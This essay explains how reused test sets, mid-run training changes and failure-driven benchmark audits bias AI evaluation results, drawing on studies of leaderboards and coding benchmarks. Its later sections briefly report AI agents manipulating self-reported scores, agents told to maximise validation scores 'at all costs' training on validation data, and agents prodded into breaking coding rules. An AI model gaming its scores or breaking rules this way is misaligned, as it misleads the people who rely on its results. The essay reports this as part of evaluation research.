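The winner's curse comes from a single choice among existing models. Most teams then use the scores to decide what to train next, score the new model on the same questions, and repeat this for months. Statisticians call this *adaptive data analysis*, meaning that the choice of each analysis depends on earlier results from the same data. It can cause much larger errors than a single choice, because the team can fit each new model a little more closely to the quirks of those questions, even if nobody reads them.

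### Why feedback makes the error larger

Suppose a team fixes a list of *k* models before scoring any of them on *n* questions. The largest error among the *k* scores is then at most of the order of √(log *k*/*n*), which grows very slowly with *k*. With 1,000 questions, the team can be 95% sure that one score is within 4.3 points of the model's true accuracy, and 95% sure that 1,000 scores are all within 7.3 points. (These margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is cautious because it holds for any true accuracy.)

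If each model depends on earlier scores, the error can be of the order of √(*k*/*n*), because many different models might arise. A score on *n* questions has *n* + 1 possible values, and each value could lead the team to train a different model next. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that after *k* rounds the team could have scored any of about (*n* + 1)^(*k*−1) models. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of possible models, and that logarithm is roughly *k* log *n* instead of log *k*.

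### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that can produce errors of this size. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. An attacker submits lists of random answers, keeps every list that scores above 50%, and answers each question with the majority vote of those lists. The table shows the expected scores.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | True accuracy |
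|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0% | 57% | 50% |
| 400 | 54.7% | 64% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 72% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 55.7% | 87% | 50% |

A list that scores above 50% is right on about 51.3% of the questions on average. Each list's advantage is luck, but the vote adds up hundreds of these advantages. With 1,000 lists, the final score is 22 points too high, three times the margin that would cover 1,000 models fixed in advance. The attack needs only one round of feedback, because only the last submission depends on the scores. Rounding the scores to whole percentages would not prevent it, because the attack still works when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√*n*, or about 3 points here.

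Many developers combine small changes that each seemed to raise the test score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst doing this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set, although no classifier could average better than 50% on new data.

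### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout. The team may study one set of questions freely, while a program called Thresholdout guards a second, hidden set (the holdout). For each model the team wants to check, the program takes these steps:

1. It scores the model on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points with a little random noise added, it reports the score on the open set.
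3. If they differ by more, it reports the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The team learns almost nothing about the hidden questions when the scores agree, and the noise masks the effect of any single question when they disagree. This is a form of *differential privacy*, a guarantee that changing one item in a dataset hardly alters the chance of any given output. The guarantee weakens only gradually as answers accumulate, even when each answer influences the next model. The team can therefore check a number of models exponential in *n*, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than *n*².

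In the simulation, Thresholdout's reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the truth, and the analyst could still find real patterns when the data contained them. But Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires. A team that wants 1,000 answers accurate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement, would need about 7 million hidden questions by their formula.

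Later researchers improved such guarantees, but Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2020) found in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that even the improved guarantees beat using fresh data for each round only when the dataset and the number of rounds are both very large. In their alternative, Guess and Check, the analyst proposes an estimate and a margin of error, and a program checks them on hidden data. Only wrong guesses greatly reduce how many more checks the hidden data can support, so an analyst who rarely overfits can keep using it for a long time.

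### The Ladder

A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best model so far. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if a model beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 2 points, the reported score can rise only about 50 times, however many models people submit, so people can learn little about the hidden answers from the scores.

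The Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which depends only weakly on the number of submissions but shrinks slowly as the test grows. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its margin automatically, to one standard error of the difference between the new model and the best one. For the two post-training recipes, that would be about 1.4 points. When they tried the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, this version's error was no larger than chance variation among the random lists would explain. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real contest on the machine-learning platform Kaggle and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had.

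The guarantee is for one participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A team that gives each of ten AI agents its own Ladder on the same test and lets them share results should expect a similar increase. Hardt (2017) showed in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that a determined attacker can also bias the original Ladder. Hardt's version adds noise to resist the attack and reduces the error to roughly the order of 1/*n*^0.4.

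No efficient method can give accurate answers about every model indefinitely. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved the first limit, and Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered it to about *n*² adaptive queries for a sample of *n* examples. In their proof, an analyst who knows the distribution the data come from uses encrypted queries to work out which examples are in the sample, then asks a query for which that sample is misleading. Like most cryptography, the result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For data with enough attributes, a similar limit holds even with unlimited computing power. The Ladder avoids the limit because it does not give an accurate score for every model.

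### What happened in real competitions

Real test sets have stayed much more reliable under reuse than the worst case would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, whose scores participants see during the contest, and a private part, whose scores it reveals at the end. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public scores.

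In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was under 2 points and about as likely to favour the public part as the private part. One competition had more than 35,000 submissions and still showed little sign of overfitting. Five competitions had larger gaps, but in one the public and private parts were not random samples of the same data, and the other four had very small test sets or data from only seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions in the largest competitions, the gaps were about 1 point or less. Some of these gaps were larger than chance would explain, so mild overfitting probably occurred.

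Evidence from image recognition is similar. Researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11–14% on the new ImageNet set, largely because the new images differed from the old ones. Models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too.

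### Why the worst case is rare

One reason is that researchers tend to build similar models. Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet models agreed on far more images than their accuracies alone would imply. If two models give nearly the same answers, quirks of the test set affect their scores about equally. By accounting for this similarity, Mania and colleagues achieved a fourfold improvement over the standard guarantee for models fixed in advance.

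People may also use only part of the feedback they receive. Blum and Hardt observed that researchers who look only at whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. That explanation is weaker for benchmarks that report several scores per model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that, over a certain range, valid reuse becomes exponentially more demanding as the number of criteria grows. It also describes simple attacks that exploit this richer feedback on four language-model benchmarks.

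A third explanation is that good training methods have short descriptions. Only a limited number of methods can be described in a few words, so the chosen one cannot contain much information about particular test questions. In June 2026, Bertran, Roth and Wu tested this idea in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI agents on eight datasets that covered tables, images, text and reward models.

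One agent, the explorer, trained models and repeatedly saw their scores on the same validation set. A second agent summarised the explorer's method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent received only this summary and the training data. It came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new best. Without a summary, the third agent only matched the explorer's first attempt.

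Bertran and colleagues then replaced the explorer's scores with a single bit indicating whether the latest model was the best so far. For all eight datasets, its models did as well as before or slightly better on data the explorer never saw. This suggests that the exact scores added little useful information.

The short-description account also predicts that gains from overfitting should disappear in the summary. To test this, Bertran and colleagues let explorers see the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". For some tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. The third agent, now given 128-token summaries, reproduced none of these 38 inflated results. It also failed to reproduce the results at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

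The experiments support the account, but the formal guarantee for short summaries is weak. With 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The deliberate overfitting was extreme, because agents often trained directly on the validation examples. A summary might not reveal overfitting of a point or two that a team had built up over hundreds of ordinary decisions. If the language model had memorised validation data before the experiment began, a short summary could draw on that memory.

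### Small safety tests and automated search

All eight validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. Many safety tests are far smaller. The sample protocol's 300 harmful requests are enough for one test, but not for retesting after each of several repairs. Suppose a model complies with 3% of harmful requests, including nine of the 300. The developer edits the model's instructions until it refuses those nine, then repeats the test. The model now passes, although it may still comply with nearly 3% of other harmful requests.

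Automated search can quickly overfit a small test set. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for ways to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could see only its prediction error on six models. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

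Agents that do machine-learning research have a similar problem. *AIRA_2* (2026) attributes part of the gap between the agents' validation and test scores to using the same validation set to guide the search and to pick the final answer. Part of the gap also comes from agents manipulating scores they report themselves. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers the untested hypothesis that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods an agent uses, so the number of submissions may not be the best measure of the risk.

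### Sealed and retired test sets

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable. They may be right when the test set is large and people make decisions slowly. But a team with 1,000 questions, or an agent that can try hundreds of changes overnight, has much less protection against overfitting to the test set.

The team should first count how many times it has used the test. Each time a person or agent scores a model, the team can record what they saw and what they decided. This record also lets the team estimate how far off a score could be. Suppose the team used its 1,000 questions for ten decisions and then scored an eleventh model. If each earlier use gave only a yes or no, there were 2¹⁰ possible sequences of answers, so the eleventh model was one of at most 1,024 possibilities. The 95% margin for its score is then 7.3 points,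 compared with 4.3 if the test had never been used before. If the team saw exact scores, there were 1,001¹⁰ possible sequences, and the margin is 19 points.

These margins assume the worst about how the team used its feedback, but they show why it helps to make feedback coarser. During development, a script can report only whether a model beat the previous best, not its score in each subject or the questions it got wrong. Before they began, Bertran and colleagues limited themselves to 50 looks and seven improvements. This gave 95% margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on their five classification tasks. They warn that the guarantee fails if someone chooses the limits after seeing the answers.

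To support its final claim, the team needs a sealed test set that has not influenced any earlier decision, like the 1,000 final questions in the sample protocol. Splitting questions randomly between the sealed and development sets makes a gap in scores easier to interpret. Questions from the same document or person should all go into the same set.

After the team opens the sealed set, the score is still a fair estimate for the model tested. But if the team uses that score to improve the recipe, it should use the set only for development from then on, even if nobody has read the questions. The team then needs a new sealed set to test the next model. A team that expects to need four such estimates could write 4,000 questions at the start and seal them in four random batches of 1,000.

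## Changing the reward or the training recipe mid-run

A sealed test set can show how good the final model is, but not which of the team's decisions made it good. Suppose the new recipe's score drops at step 2,500, the team halves the learning rate, and the next score is 5 points higher. The score might have risen just as much without the change, but the team will probably conclude that the change worked.

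### Why scores before and after a change mislead

The model would have kept improving without the change. If accuracy had been rising by a point every 500 steps, the team should expect another point over the next 500 even if it changes nothing. Progress also tends to slow during a run, so a late change can appear to help less than an early one even if it helped more.

Every score after step 2,500 reflects both learning rates, because training always has lasting effects. The same problem can arise in a crossover trial, where each patient gets both treatments in turn, with a pause between them so that the first can wear off. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* notes that this design may not be feasible when a treatment has lasting effects.

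The third problem is that people usually change a run after a bad score, and a bad score is often partly bad luck. Suppose the model's true accuracy is flat and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about what the team would see on its 300 monitoring questions if the errors of successive checkpoints had a correlation of 0.5. If the team intervenes whenever a score falls at least 4 points below the trend, those scores will be 4.7 points below it on average. The next score will be on the trend on average, so the score will rise by about 4.7 points even if the change does nothing.

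| Fall that triggers a change | How often noise alone causes it | Average rise at the next score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16% of checks | 3.1 points |
| 3 points | 6.7% of checks | 3.9 points |
| 4 points | 2.3% of checks | 4.7 points |
| 5 points | 0.6% of checks | 5.6 points |

Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts that Francis Galton discovered it when he found that tall parents' children were, on average, shorter than their parents. Medicine has the same problem as AI training, because people seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst. *The need to control for regression to the mean* points out that almost any treatment will then seem to work, and that comparison with a placebo group corrects for this because the placebo patients recover too.

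If the team compares the new score with the average of the last five, instead of the last one alone, the false rise shrinks to less than a point. But averaging doesn't correct for the trend, and it doesn't help a team that intervenes because progress has stalled. Suppose a run has gone ten scores without improving, and the team changes something and watches five more. Even if true accuracy stays flat, the best of the 15 scores will be among the last five a third of the time by chance.

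Meta's OPT-175B, a language model from 2022, is an early and well-documented example of a training run that was changed many times. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3, and tried a simpler optimizer but switched back when progress stalled. Resetting a numerical scaling factor helped the run recover from some divergences but not others.

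Zhang and colleagues write that their learning-rate changes "had clear effects" on how well the model predicted unseen text. The run recovered, so the remedies were enough in combination, but a team that keeps trying remedies until a run recovers will tend to credit the last one. Lowering the learning rate also brings a quick gain in almost any run. Marin describes this as easy performance available at any time in a retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter model, because a lower rate removes fluctuations that a high one causes. A drop in loss after the learning rate is lowered therefore does not show that the change improved the final model.

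### Changing the reward

A new learning rate changes how the model learns, while a new reward, like a new grader, also changes what the training curve measures. The team therefore can't directly compare an average of 0.52 under the old reward with 0.60 under the new one.

The nearest equivalent in medicine is changing a trial's primary endpoint, the main outcome it measures. *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed* (Evans, 2007) cites a comparison of protocols with published articles in which 62% of 102 Danish trials had changed, added or dropped at least one primary endpoint. According to Evans, such a change can be legitimate if the decision is independent of the trial's own data. Reviewers should ask where the new information came from, whether anyone had reviewed interim results, and who made the decision.

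ACTT-1, a trial of remdesivir for COVID-19, had good grounds for changing its primary outcome because the information behind the change came from outside the trial. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* recounts that data in early 2020 suggested the illness could last longer than expected. The organisers switched from patients' condition on day 15 to their time to recovery, and kept the original measure as a secondary outcome. A leukaemia trial had weaker grounds because it relied on its own results. According to *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, its investigators said they replaced the remission rate with survival without progression because one treatment group had a significantly lower response rate.

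CAPRICORN, a trial of a heart drug, shows how a cautious change can make it harder to establish an effect. Fewer patients were dying than expected, so the steering committee added a combined outcome of death or cardiovascular hospital admission. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, uses the committee's explanation as an example and notes that the analysis behind the change was masked. The committee split its 5% error rate, assigning 4.5% to the combined outcome and 0.5% to death alone. A p-value of 0.03 for deaths would have been statistically significant under the original plan, but not under the new one.

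A protocol that permits a change doesn't necessarily justify it either. The protocol of ISCHEMIA, a heart-disease trial, let an independent panel extend follow-up or change the endpoint if too few patients across the whole trial had an event. The endpoint changed 11 months before the trial's expected end. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* objects that longer follow-up would have improved precision and kept the original question. Similarly, an AI team whose scores are too noisy can add test questions before it considers a new measure.

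Changes to the reward rarely pass Evans's test, because engineers watch the reward throughout training. The case for a change is stronger if someone finds the fault by reading the grader's code than if they go looking for it after a week of poor results.

Whatever the reason for the change, the team can find out how much of a jump in the curve comes from the new definition. It saves the model's answers to the same prompts before and after the change, and scores both sets with both rewards. It also keeps an outside measure, here accuracy according to grader version 3, that plays no part in training and stays fixed throughout. The results might look like this:

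| Answers saved at | Old reward | New reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,500 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 60% |
| Step 3,000 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 61% |

The training curve jumps from 0.52 to 0.60. Of that rise, 0.05 comes from the new reward scoring the same step-2,500 answers more generously. The other 0.03 is real improvement as measured by the new reward, compared with 0.01 by the old reward. Accuracy, which the team set out to improve, rises by a point. If the new reward had risen and accuracy had not, the model might have been exploiting a flaw in the new reward. None of these figures shows that the change of reward caused the improvement.

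Rescoring can also catch mistakes before a new reward is used in training. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that supervises and adjusts reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, while they are in progress. The agents can test a proposed reward on stored answers. In one run, an agent tried to remove a penalty for answers that were cut off. Another agent read the code and found that the change could also disable the penalty for repetition. When Tang and colleagues later replayed both versions on invented examples, the faulty one scored repetitive answers 1.0 instead of 0.3.

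But stored answers come from a model trained on the old reward. Once the model trains on the new reward, it may find a loophole that none of those answers used, so AutoRL also keeps its evaluation questions, grader and sampling fixed while the agents repair the training grader. Before approving a change, the coordinating agent checks that it can compare the results with a reference from before the change.

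A measure can mislead even if it stays fixed throughout a run. When Marin lengthened the periods in which it lowered its 8B model's learning rate, loss fell on some collections of text and rose on others. Its engineers traced the rise to texts that, unlike the training data, ended in a space. The model had learned the format of its training data better, which increased its loss on texts that didn't follow that format.

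### Forks as concurrent controls

To find out what a change did, the team needs to know what would have happened without it. The team can return to the checkpoint from before the change and train two branches from it, one with the change and one without. The branch without the change is a concurrent control that shares the other branch's history, including the unlucky score. In the earlier example, both branches would rise by 4.7 points on average, so the gap between them would show only the effect of the change.

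The team should also restart the control branch instead of using the original run's later scores, because restarting can affect training. It should train each branch with several random seeds. The table shows how precisely the team could measure the effect if final scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds. The margins include the uncertainty from estimating that standard deviation from the same runs.

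| Runs per branch | Standard error of the gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | Unknown without earlier runs |
| 2 | 1.5 points | ±6.5 points |
| 4 | 1.1 points | ±2.6 points |
| 8 | 0.75 points | ±1.6 points |

Four runs per branch from step 2,500 to step 5,000 would use as much compute as four complete runs. The team could use them to estimate the average effect of making this change at this checkpoint and then training for another 2,500 steps. All eight runs share one history, so the team would need forks from several independently trained models to find out whether the change would help a different run. The eight runs also would not show what would happen if the team made the change at step 0.

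The length of the branches can reverse the result, as Marin's 32-billion-parameter model shows. Its loss kept spiking, and limiting the gradients and updates made the spikes smaller but didn't stop them. Marin restarted from the checkpoint at step 80,000, first with a rebuilt optimizer state and then with a different optimizer, but both runs became unstable again. It then returned to that checkpoint and added QK-Norm, which normalises the queries and keys in the attention layers. The loss rose at first, recovered after about 300 steps, or 10 billion tokens, and then stopped spiking. A branch that stopped after 100 steps would have suggested that QK-Norm was harmful.

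This is better evidence than most before-and-after comparisons. The two failed attempts served as rough controls, and training stayed stable for 80,000 steps, far longer than it would have by luck. The controls were not exact because the run with QK-Norm also repeated the learning rate warmup.

A fork that changes several things at once shows only their combined effect. The Marin team trained two versions of the 32B model's final phase from step 160,000, with the same learning-rate schedule. The second version shuffled its data better, used different math data and later added Python code. It scored 42.7% on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 29.3% for the first version, and 69.1% on GSM8K, a math test, compared with 54.7%. The added code may explain the coding gain, but no fork tested it alone. Part of the GSM8K gain may come from removing GSM8K test questions that the first version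 had trained on in a different format, which the Marin team believes lowered its score on the standard format.

Marin's short experiments for the 8B model were cleaner. Each started from a mostly trained model, lowered the learning rate, and replaced about 30% of the usual data with a candidate source. The control kept the usual data. Without it, any gain from the falling learning rate would have looked like a benefit of the new data. Sources that people consider high quality, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia, improved the loss on similar text but not performance on tasks. The best mixture was 70% usual data, 15% high-quality text and 15% FLAN, a collection of instruction-following examples. With 30% FLAN and no high-quality text, the model did worse than the control.

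### Choosing the branch point afterwards

A fork can still be biased if researchers choose where to branch after seeing how the original run ended. Suppose final scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, and researchers fork the worst of five finished runs. A new continuation with no change would beat the original by 5.8 points on average, because the researchers chose an unlucky run as the control.

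*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents training language models rarely abandoned their first training method, even when it had stopped working. For each of three finished runs, the researchers returned to a checkpoint and told the agent to switch from training on example answers to a method that included reinforcement learning. They compared the result with the original run under the same remaining time budget. The switch raised the final score from 47.8% to 65.2% on GSM8K and from 52.0% to 62.8% on HumanEval. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, it raised the number solved from zero to two.

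Lim and colleagues picked the runs at random, but chose the branch points and the new methods after the runs had finished. On GSM8K, the control was poor. The same agent setup averaged 77.3% over three other runs without any instruction to switch, which is higher than the switched branch's score.

In a third set of branches, the researchers told the agent only to reconsider its method, and it kept the old one every time. The HumanEval branch scored 31.7%, about 20 points below the original run, although both used the same basic method. That gap, which could be due to luck, is nearly twice the gain after switching methods. With one run per branch, nobody can tell how much of that gain came from the switch.

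Lim and colleagues call these comparisons case studies and conclude that a better result was reachable from each checkpoint. One successful branch is enough to support that conclusion on GSM8K and HumanEval, but two problems on AIME are weak evidence. To estimate how much switching helps on average, researchers would have to choose branch points by a rule fixed in advance and run both branches several times.

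### One change or a policy of changing things

A team that watches a run for weeks may intervene dozens of times, and the effects need not add up. Suppose it has two chances to halve the learning rate, with these results:

| When the team halves the rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 60% |
| Only at the first chance | 62% |
| Only at the second chance | 62% |
| Both times | 62.5% |

Each change is worth 2 points alone, but the two together are worth only 2.5. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, define three estimands that keep such effects apart:

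- The effect of intervening once while chance decides all later interventions. For the first halving, this is 1.25 points, the average of the 2 points it adds if no second halving follows and the 0.5 points it adds if one does.
- The effect of intervening once and never again, which is 2 points.
- The gain from following a whole policy instead of never intervening, which is 2.5 points for a team that always halves the rate.

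The effect of intervening now is E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | *h*], where *h* is everything that has happened so far and π is the rule for later decisions. Y(1; π) is the final outcome if the team intervenes now, and Y(0; π) is the final outcome if it does not. The team follows π afterward in both cases. The two single-intervention effects differ only in π. The policy gain compares the average outcome when a policy applies from the start with the average when nobody ever intervenes.

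To estimate these quantities, at each eligible point in a run, a program records the history so far, randomly decides whether to intervene, and then lets the run continue. Sawarni and colleagues did this with AI agents, not with training runs. In a simulated customer-service job, a stronger model reviewed about half of an agent's proposed actions. From 2,280 such runs, they estimated the gain from nine policies, such as reviewing every request for order details. They then tried each policy directly in 456 runs. All nine policies appeared to help, and for eight, the direct result fell within the 95% interval from the randomised runs.

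The timing of an intervention also mattered. In a coding exercise, Sawarni and colleagues randomly sent an agent messages encouraging it to break the rules. A message after the first failed attempt raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points, while a message after the fifth, with one attempt left, raised it by 9.4 points. They also considered a policy of sending a message only to agents that had already received one. This policy never sends a first message, so its gain is zero by definition, whatever effect a second message might have.

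Estimating the effect of one intervention when later ones are random requires only the known coin-toss probabilities. The other two estimates also require a statistical model of how effects depend on the history, and their intervals are reliable only if that model is right. Nobody can afford thousands of large training runs, but a lab could use this design on small models to learn which kinds of change tend to help.

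For a large run, a simpler test is to train some models under supervision and others with a fixed recipe. Tang and colleagues did this with one run of each kind. By step 190, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised by AutoRL scored 37.9% on the monitoring problems, compared with 30.3% for the fixed recipe. Their best scores were further apart, at 41.6% and 31.3%, but the researchers scored the supervised run twice as often, which gave it more chances of a lucky high score.

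The monitoring problems also came from four of the nine benchmarks in the final comparison, so the agents had guided training using some of the questions that later measured their success. IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, was not among those four, and the supervised model scored 36.8% on it, compared with 27.0% for the other model. The advantage therefore extended beyond the questions the agents had monitored, although a second pair of runs might show a different gap.

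It is harder to say which of AutoRL's 20 changes mattered. After a long plateau, the score rose from 29.2% at step 130 to 32.9% at step 135. The last change before that, at step 129, encouraged more varied answers, and Tang and colleagues suggest it may have contributed. But the rise is 14 more correct answers out of 380, which could easily be luck. The later rise above 41% was too large to put down to luck, but by then the agents had changed the run at least three more times.

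The benefit of supervision also depends on the supervisor. With a different language model as supervisor, AutoRL's best score was 32.9%. *Interactive Training* acknowledges that different experts may make different changes to the same run and get different outcomes. A comparison between supervised and fixed runs therefore measures the value of a particular supervisor, whether a team or a set of agents.

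### What the final model shows about its recipe

Marin's 8B model went through five unplanned training phases. About 2.7 trillion tokens into training, the team moved to new hardware, tripled the batch size, raised the learning rate, changed its schedule and corrected a setting for how the model tracks word positions. The finished model averaged 66.6% over 19 tests, compared with 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, though the team warns that many of the test questions appear in common training data.

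This shows that a run can still produce a competitive model after many changes. It does not show that each change helped, and Marin says some were accidents or corrections of earlier mistakes. It also does not show how well a model would do if trained with the final settings from the start.

To test the recipe, a team has to decide whether it consists of the specific changes made during the run or the rules behind them. A fixed schedule copied from the log of interventions may not suit a new run. For example, if the team halved the learning rate at step 2,500 because the loss had spiked, the next run may have no spike there. A rule such as "halve the rate after a spike" would carry over better, provided the team writes down what counts as a spike.

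The compute reported for a recipe should include training that the team discarded. Marin counts 6.4 trillion tokens of training in its final 32B model. That total excludes the 1.1 trillion tokens used in the abandoned first version of the last phase, and the failed attempts to stop the spikes. A comparison with another recipe should therefore add at least 17% to Marin's training compute, unless the next team could avoid those failures by learning from them.

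## Removing, correcting and adding test items

Test sets contain mistakes, and people usually find them after they have started scoring models. An answer key may be wrong, a question may refer to a missing figure, or a program that checks code may reject correct solutions. A team should remove or correct such items. But people tend to look for faults among the items that a model got wrong, usually the model they care about most, and this can give two equally good models different scores.

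### How inspecting failures favours one model

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, take a test of 1,000 items. Of these, 900 are sound, and each model solves 70% of them. The other 100 are broken, and each model passes half of them by luck. Both models score 68% overall, two percentage points below their score on the sound items.

The team that built model A now reads through A's failures and removes the 50 broken items among them. Each removal is justified on its own. But A passed all 50 of the broken items that remain, while B passed only about 25 of them. A now scores 71.6% (680 of 950) and B scores 68.9% (655 of 950).

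If the models disagree on a fifth of the sound items, the usual test will now show A as better about 40% of the time, instead of 2.5%. Correcting the 50 items instead of removing them hardly helps, because A would then score 71.5% and B 69.0%.

The next table shows what happens when the team chooses the items in other ways. Model C is as good as the other two, but nobody looked at its answers.

| Items the team inspects | Broken items removed | Model A | Model B | Model C |
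|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Those A failed | 50 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Those both A and B failed | 25 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 68.5% |
| Those A or B failed | 75 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| All | 100 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Inspecting both models' failures is fair to A and B, but it leaves C more than a point behind. On a public benchmark, this puts every model outside the audit at a disadvantage, including future models.

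Adding items can cause the same problem in reverse. Suppose the team starts with the 900 sound items, writes 300 more, and keeps only the 90 that A fails because they seem suitably hard. If the models also disagree on a fifth of the 300 new items, B solves about 30 of those 90. B then leads by about 3 points, although the models are equally good.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark.

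The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI looked for faults in the problems that remained unsolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they found. They judged 59.4% of the 138 problems to be materially flawed:

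- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so solutions that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

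The audit found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. It does not show whether the true share is higher, or by how much. The 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model, o3, often failed, and faulty tests make models fail. Since o3 consistently solved the other 362, few of them can have tests that reject most correct solutions, but some may have tests that accept wrong ones.

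The audit was a sensible way to find out why progress had slowed. If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. But the audit would be a poor basis for a corrected leaderboard, because removing only those 82 problems would favour o3 and any models that tend to fail where o3 does.

Some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, which OpenAI took as a sign of contamination, meaning that the model had seen the problems or their solutions in training. The tests for one problem required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

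OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or precise wording from the description. This shows that each model had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised its score. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

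An audit of failures would have missed one of the main faults in SWE-bench Pro, which is that lenient tests can pass wrong solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports that lenient tests were the most common fault in a check of 100 randomly chosen problems. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so they could not detect a solution that still required it.

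OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, screening all 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

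The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and reviewing only its failures would have missed those.

### How well disagreement reveals faults

When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is often wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them.

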